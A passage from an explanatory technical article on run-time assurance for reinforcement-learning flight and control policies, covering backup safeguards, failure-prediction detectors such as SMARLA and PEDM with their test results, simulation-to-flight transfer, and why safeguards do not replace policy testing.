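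When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the balance between pilot and backup shifted. An RL policy trained without the safeguard could push towards the floor in the same way, and the mixed commands could take it into states that its training did not cover. Testers therefore have to evaluate the policy and the safeguard together.

Some tests also involved rapid losses of speed. Guardrails had no limit to prevent these losses, and its model did not predict changes in speed.

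*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests run-time assurance on a simulated X-62A. An RL-trained network flew the aircraft towards another, and the safeguard had to steer it clear.

### What needs proof instead of the policy

If the safeguard works, the aircraft stays above 5,000 feet whatever the policy does. Engineers can support that claim without proving anything about the network, but they have to prove three other things.

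**The monitor must predict correctly.** Suppose that the real aircraft slows its descent by 40 feet per second each second instead of 50. A recovery from 200 feet per second then takes 700 feet. If the recovery starts at 5,600 feet, the aircraft drops to 4,900. An altimeter that reads 100 feet too high has the same effect. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but they need measurements to decide how large it should be.

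**The backup must work from every state in the safe set.** Lan and colleagues' walking robots often fell when one capable policy took over from another, and switching to a backup controller is the same kind of handover. The turn used in Guardrails assumes that the aircraft is upright. A dogfighting policy may well roll the aircraft upside down, so it would need a different backup or a limit on roll angle.

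The switch must act in time. In the worked example, the aircraft loses 200 feet for each extra second of delay. The switch must also return control without causing another emergency.

This tradeoff is usually worthwhile. Guardrails' model has only eight state variables, and a few formulas can describe a level turn, so a formal proof is much more feasible than for a large network. But the method requires a limit that engineers can write down. Van Wesel and Goodloe give "do not behave erratically" as an example of a driving rule that is hard to express formally, and they see no alternative for such rules to verifying the learned system itself.

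### When no safe recovery exists

An aircraft at 5,400 feet that is descending at 200 feet per second will drop to 4,800 feet even if the backup starts at once. A working safeguard would have acted earlier, but the aircraft can still reach this state if someone switches the safeguard on too late, a sensor fails or the aircraft meets a strong downdraught.

Some tasks have no safe set. The vehicle in Raz and colleagues' emergency descent has no engine power, so it cannot level out and wait for help. Its backup would have to complete the descent another way, and would be nearly as hard to verify as the policy.

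Other aircraft cause a similar problem. As with the proofs for two aircraft, a guaranteed recovery depends on assuming limits to what the other pilot will do, and at dogfighting distances there may be no guarantee without them. Training rules can set such limits, but an enemy would not obey them.

If no recovery is possible, the backup can only reduce the harm. The designers have to decide in advance which harm to accept, for example whether to break the altitude floor or risk a collision.

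### Predicting failure from test results

Run-time assurance needs a model and a backup manoeuvre. Without a usable model, engineers can train a detector to recognise when an episode is likely to end badly. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that monitors the policy's *Q-values*, its estimates of the future reward from each possible action.

SMARLA first rounds the Q-values up to multiples of a step size d. Two states belong to the same group if

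⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a.

This reduced 424,962 cart-pole states to 1,659 groups. SMARLA then records which groups an episode has visited so far. A *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses that record to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The training data came from 2,200 to 4,000 test episodes per task, more than 200 of which were failures.

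The team then ran 1,000 new episodes of each task. SMARLA raised an alarm when the upper end of its confidence interval for the probability reached 50%.

| | Cart pole | Hill car | Motorway driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 99 | 132 | 59 |
| Violations predicted | 99 | 132 | 40 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Average warning, in time steps | 104 | 74 | 3 |
| Shortest warning, in time steps | 67 | 57 | 1 |

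SMARLA did very well on the two simple tasks. On the motorway, it missed 19 of the 59 collisions, more than half of its alarms were false, and some warnings came only one step before the crash.

Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but also shortens the warning. When the team used the lower end of the confidence interval instead, the 11 false alarms on cart pole disappeared, but the shortest warning fell from 67 steps to 8.

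The policies in this study failed in 6% to 13% of episodes, which is far too often for safety-critical use. With a better policy, false alarms would become a much bigger problem. Suppose a driving policy crashes once in 10,000 episodes and SMARLA performs as it did on the motorway. In a million episodes, it would predict 68 of the 100 crashes and raise about 49,000 false alarms, or more than 700 for each correct one.

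A better policy would also give SMARLA fewer failures to learn from. With such a policy, testers would need about 2.2 million episodes to collect the 222 failed motorway episodes in SMARLA's training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that SMARLA depends on the testing, since it cannot learn from events that nobody observed. When an episode reached a group of states that was missing from the training data, they had SMARLA ignore those states. Stopping the episode instead would have been safer but would have caused more false alarms.

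The team let every episode run to its end after the alarm, so the results measure how much warning a backup would get, but not how many accidents it would prevent.

### Unfamiliar states are not always dangerous

A detector can also look for states that differ from those in training, without needing examples of failure. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested three such detectors on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. The team then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as critical if the arm dropped the box on the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

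One detector measures how far the current state is from the nearest state in its training data. Another, called PEDM, uses a learned model to predict the next state and raises an alarm if the prediction error is too large. The third predicts several steps ahead.

The three detectors were almost equal on the usual machine learning measure of how well a detector separates changed episodes from ordinary ones, averaging 0.89 or 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That measure ignores whether an alarm comes in time to help, so Haider and colleagues replayed each critical episode and froze the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came before the last moment at which freezing the arm would keep the box from falling.

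| Change | Critical episodes in 100 | Preventable by freezing | Timely alarms, nearest state | Timely alarms, PEDM | False alarms, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 52 | 51 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 10% | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 58% | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 92% | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 18% | 29% | 100% |

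For the changed tasks, the false-alarm column gives the share of harmless episodes in which PEDM raised an alarm. In ordinary use, the detectors' threshold still lets 1% of steps trigger an alarm. If steps were independent, 39% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one alarm.

Altogether, PEDM gave a timely alarm in about 122 of the 198 critical episodes. A heavy box looks like a normal one until the arm tries to lift it, so the simpler detector, which compares single states, almost never caught the danger in time. A box near the edge is visibly out of place from the start, and the simpler detector did better in those cases. An applicant therefore has to say which kinds of unfamiliar state a detector is meant to find.

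The false alarms show that unfamiliar states are not always dangerous. The arm still delivered 82 of 100 heavy boxes, and a detector that stopped it at every alarm would have prevented many of those deliveries.

The detector's effect on safety also depends on the backup action it triggers. Freezing the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical events, but only 27 of the 68 with a moving box. The other 41 would have happened even with a perfect detector. An aircraft cannot freeze, so it needs a backup manoeuvre for such a detector to be useful.

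*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new signal that compares the likelihood of a change of state with that of its reverse. The comparison did not improve detection, and a version that used only the forward direction raised alarms sooner. The paper warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore warnings, and that developers may tune detectors to a published set of test anomalies. It recommends testing detectors on kinds of anomaly that their developers have not seen.

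### How far simulated results carried over to flight

The ACE agents went from simulated dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years, so what they learned in simulation was clearly of some use in the air. It is harder to judge how closely their flights matched the simulator, because the 100,000 lines of changes could have corrected simulator errors, added new manoeuvres or both.

The X-62A flights also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the missing conditions. A policy that did well with accurate data about a cooperative F-16 might do much worse with a noisy radar track of an enemy.

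In the Guardrails flights, the team recorded both the commanded and the actual load. The aircraft slightly exceeded the load limit even though the commands stayed within it. A simulator that used the same simple model would have shown no violation.

Run-time assurance makes differences between simulation and reality easier to deal with. Testers would have to fly a huge variety of situations to check a dogfighting policy against reality, but they can check a pull-up by repeating the manoeuvre at different speeds and loads, with thousands of feet to spare, and measuring the height lost. They would still have to correct for altitude, because thinner air changes how the aircraft responds.

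### Whether a safeguard can replace tests

The Delft proposal requires safeguards at Levels B and A in addition to tests of the policy. A developer might object that if a proven backup keeps the aircraft above 5,000 feet, there is no reason to test whether the policy would too.

For a single limit, the objection has some force. If the proof holds, the policy can behave unpredictably in an untested state without breaking that limit. But no real safeguard is perfect, and the risk that remains depends on how often the aircraft needs it:

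P(limit broken) = P(policy needs the safeguard) × P(safeguard fails when needed)

Suppose the safeguard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. A well-tested policy that needs it once in 10,000 flights would break the limit once in 10 million flights, while an untested policy that needs the same safeguard on every flight would break the limit once in 1,000. Engineers can distinguish these cases only by testing the policy.

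The two failures can also have the same cause. Suppose that an altimeter reading too high causes 5% of the well-tested policy's dives below the floor, and the monitor uses the same altimeter. The monitor would miss all of those dives, and the aircraft would break the limit about once in 200,000 flights instead of once in 10 million. Giving the monitor a separate altitude sensor would help more than further testing of the policy or the monitor.

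The case for replacing tests with detectors like SMARLA and PEDM is much weaker. They miss some failures, warn too late of others, and need test or training data to work. They can add protection in states that testers overlooked, but an applicant who reduced testing because the aircraft had a detector would also weaken the detector.

Testers can run the policy in a simulator with the safeguard disconnected and count how often the policy breaks a limit. They can then reconnect the safeguard and replay the dangerous episodes, along with others that start from unusual states. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that the safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 independent recoveries without a failure.
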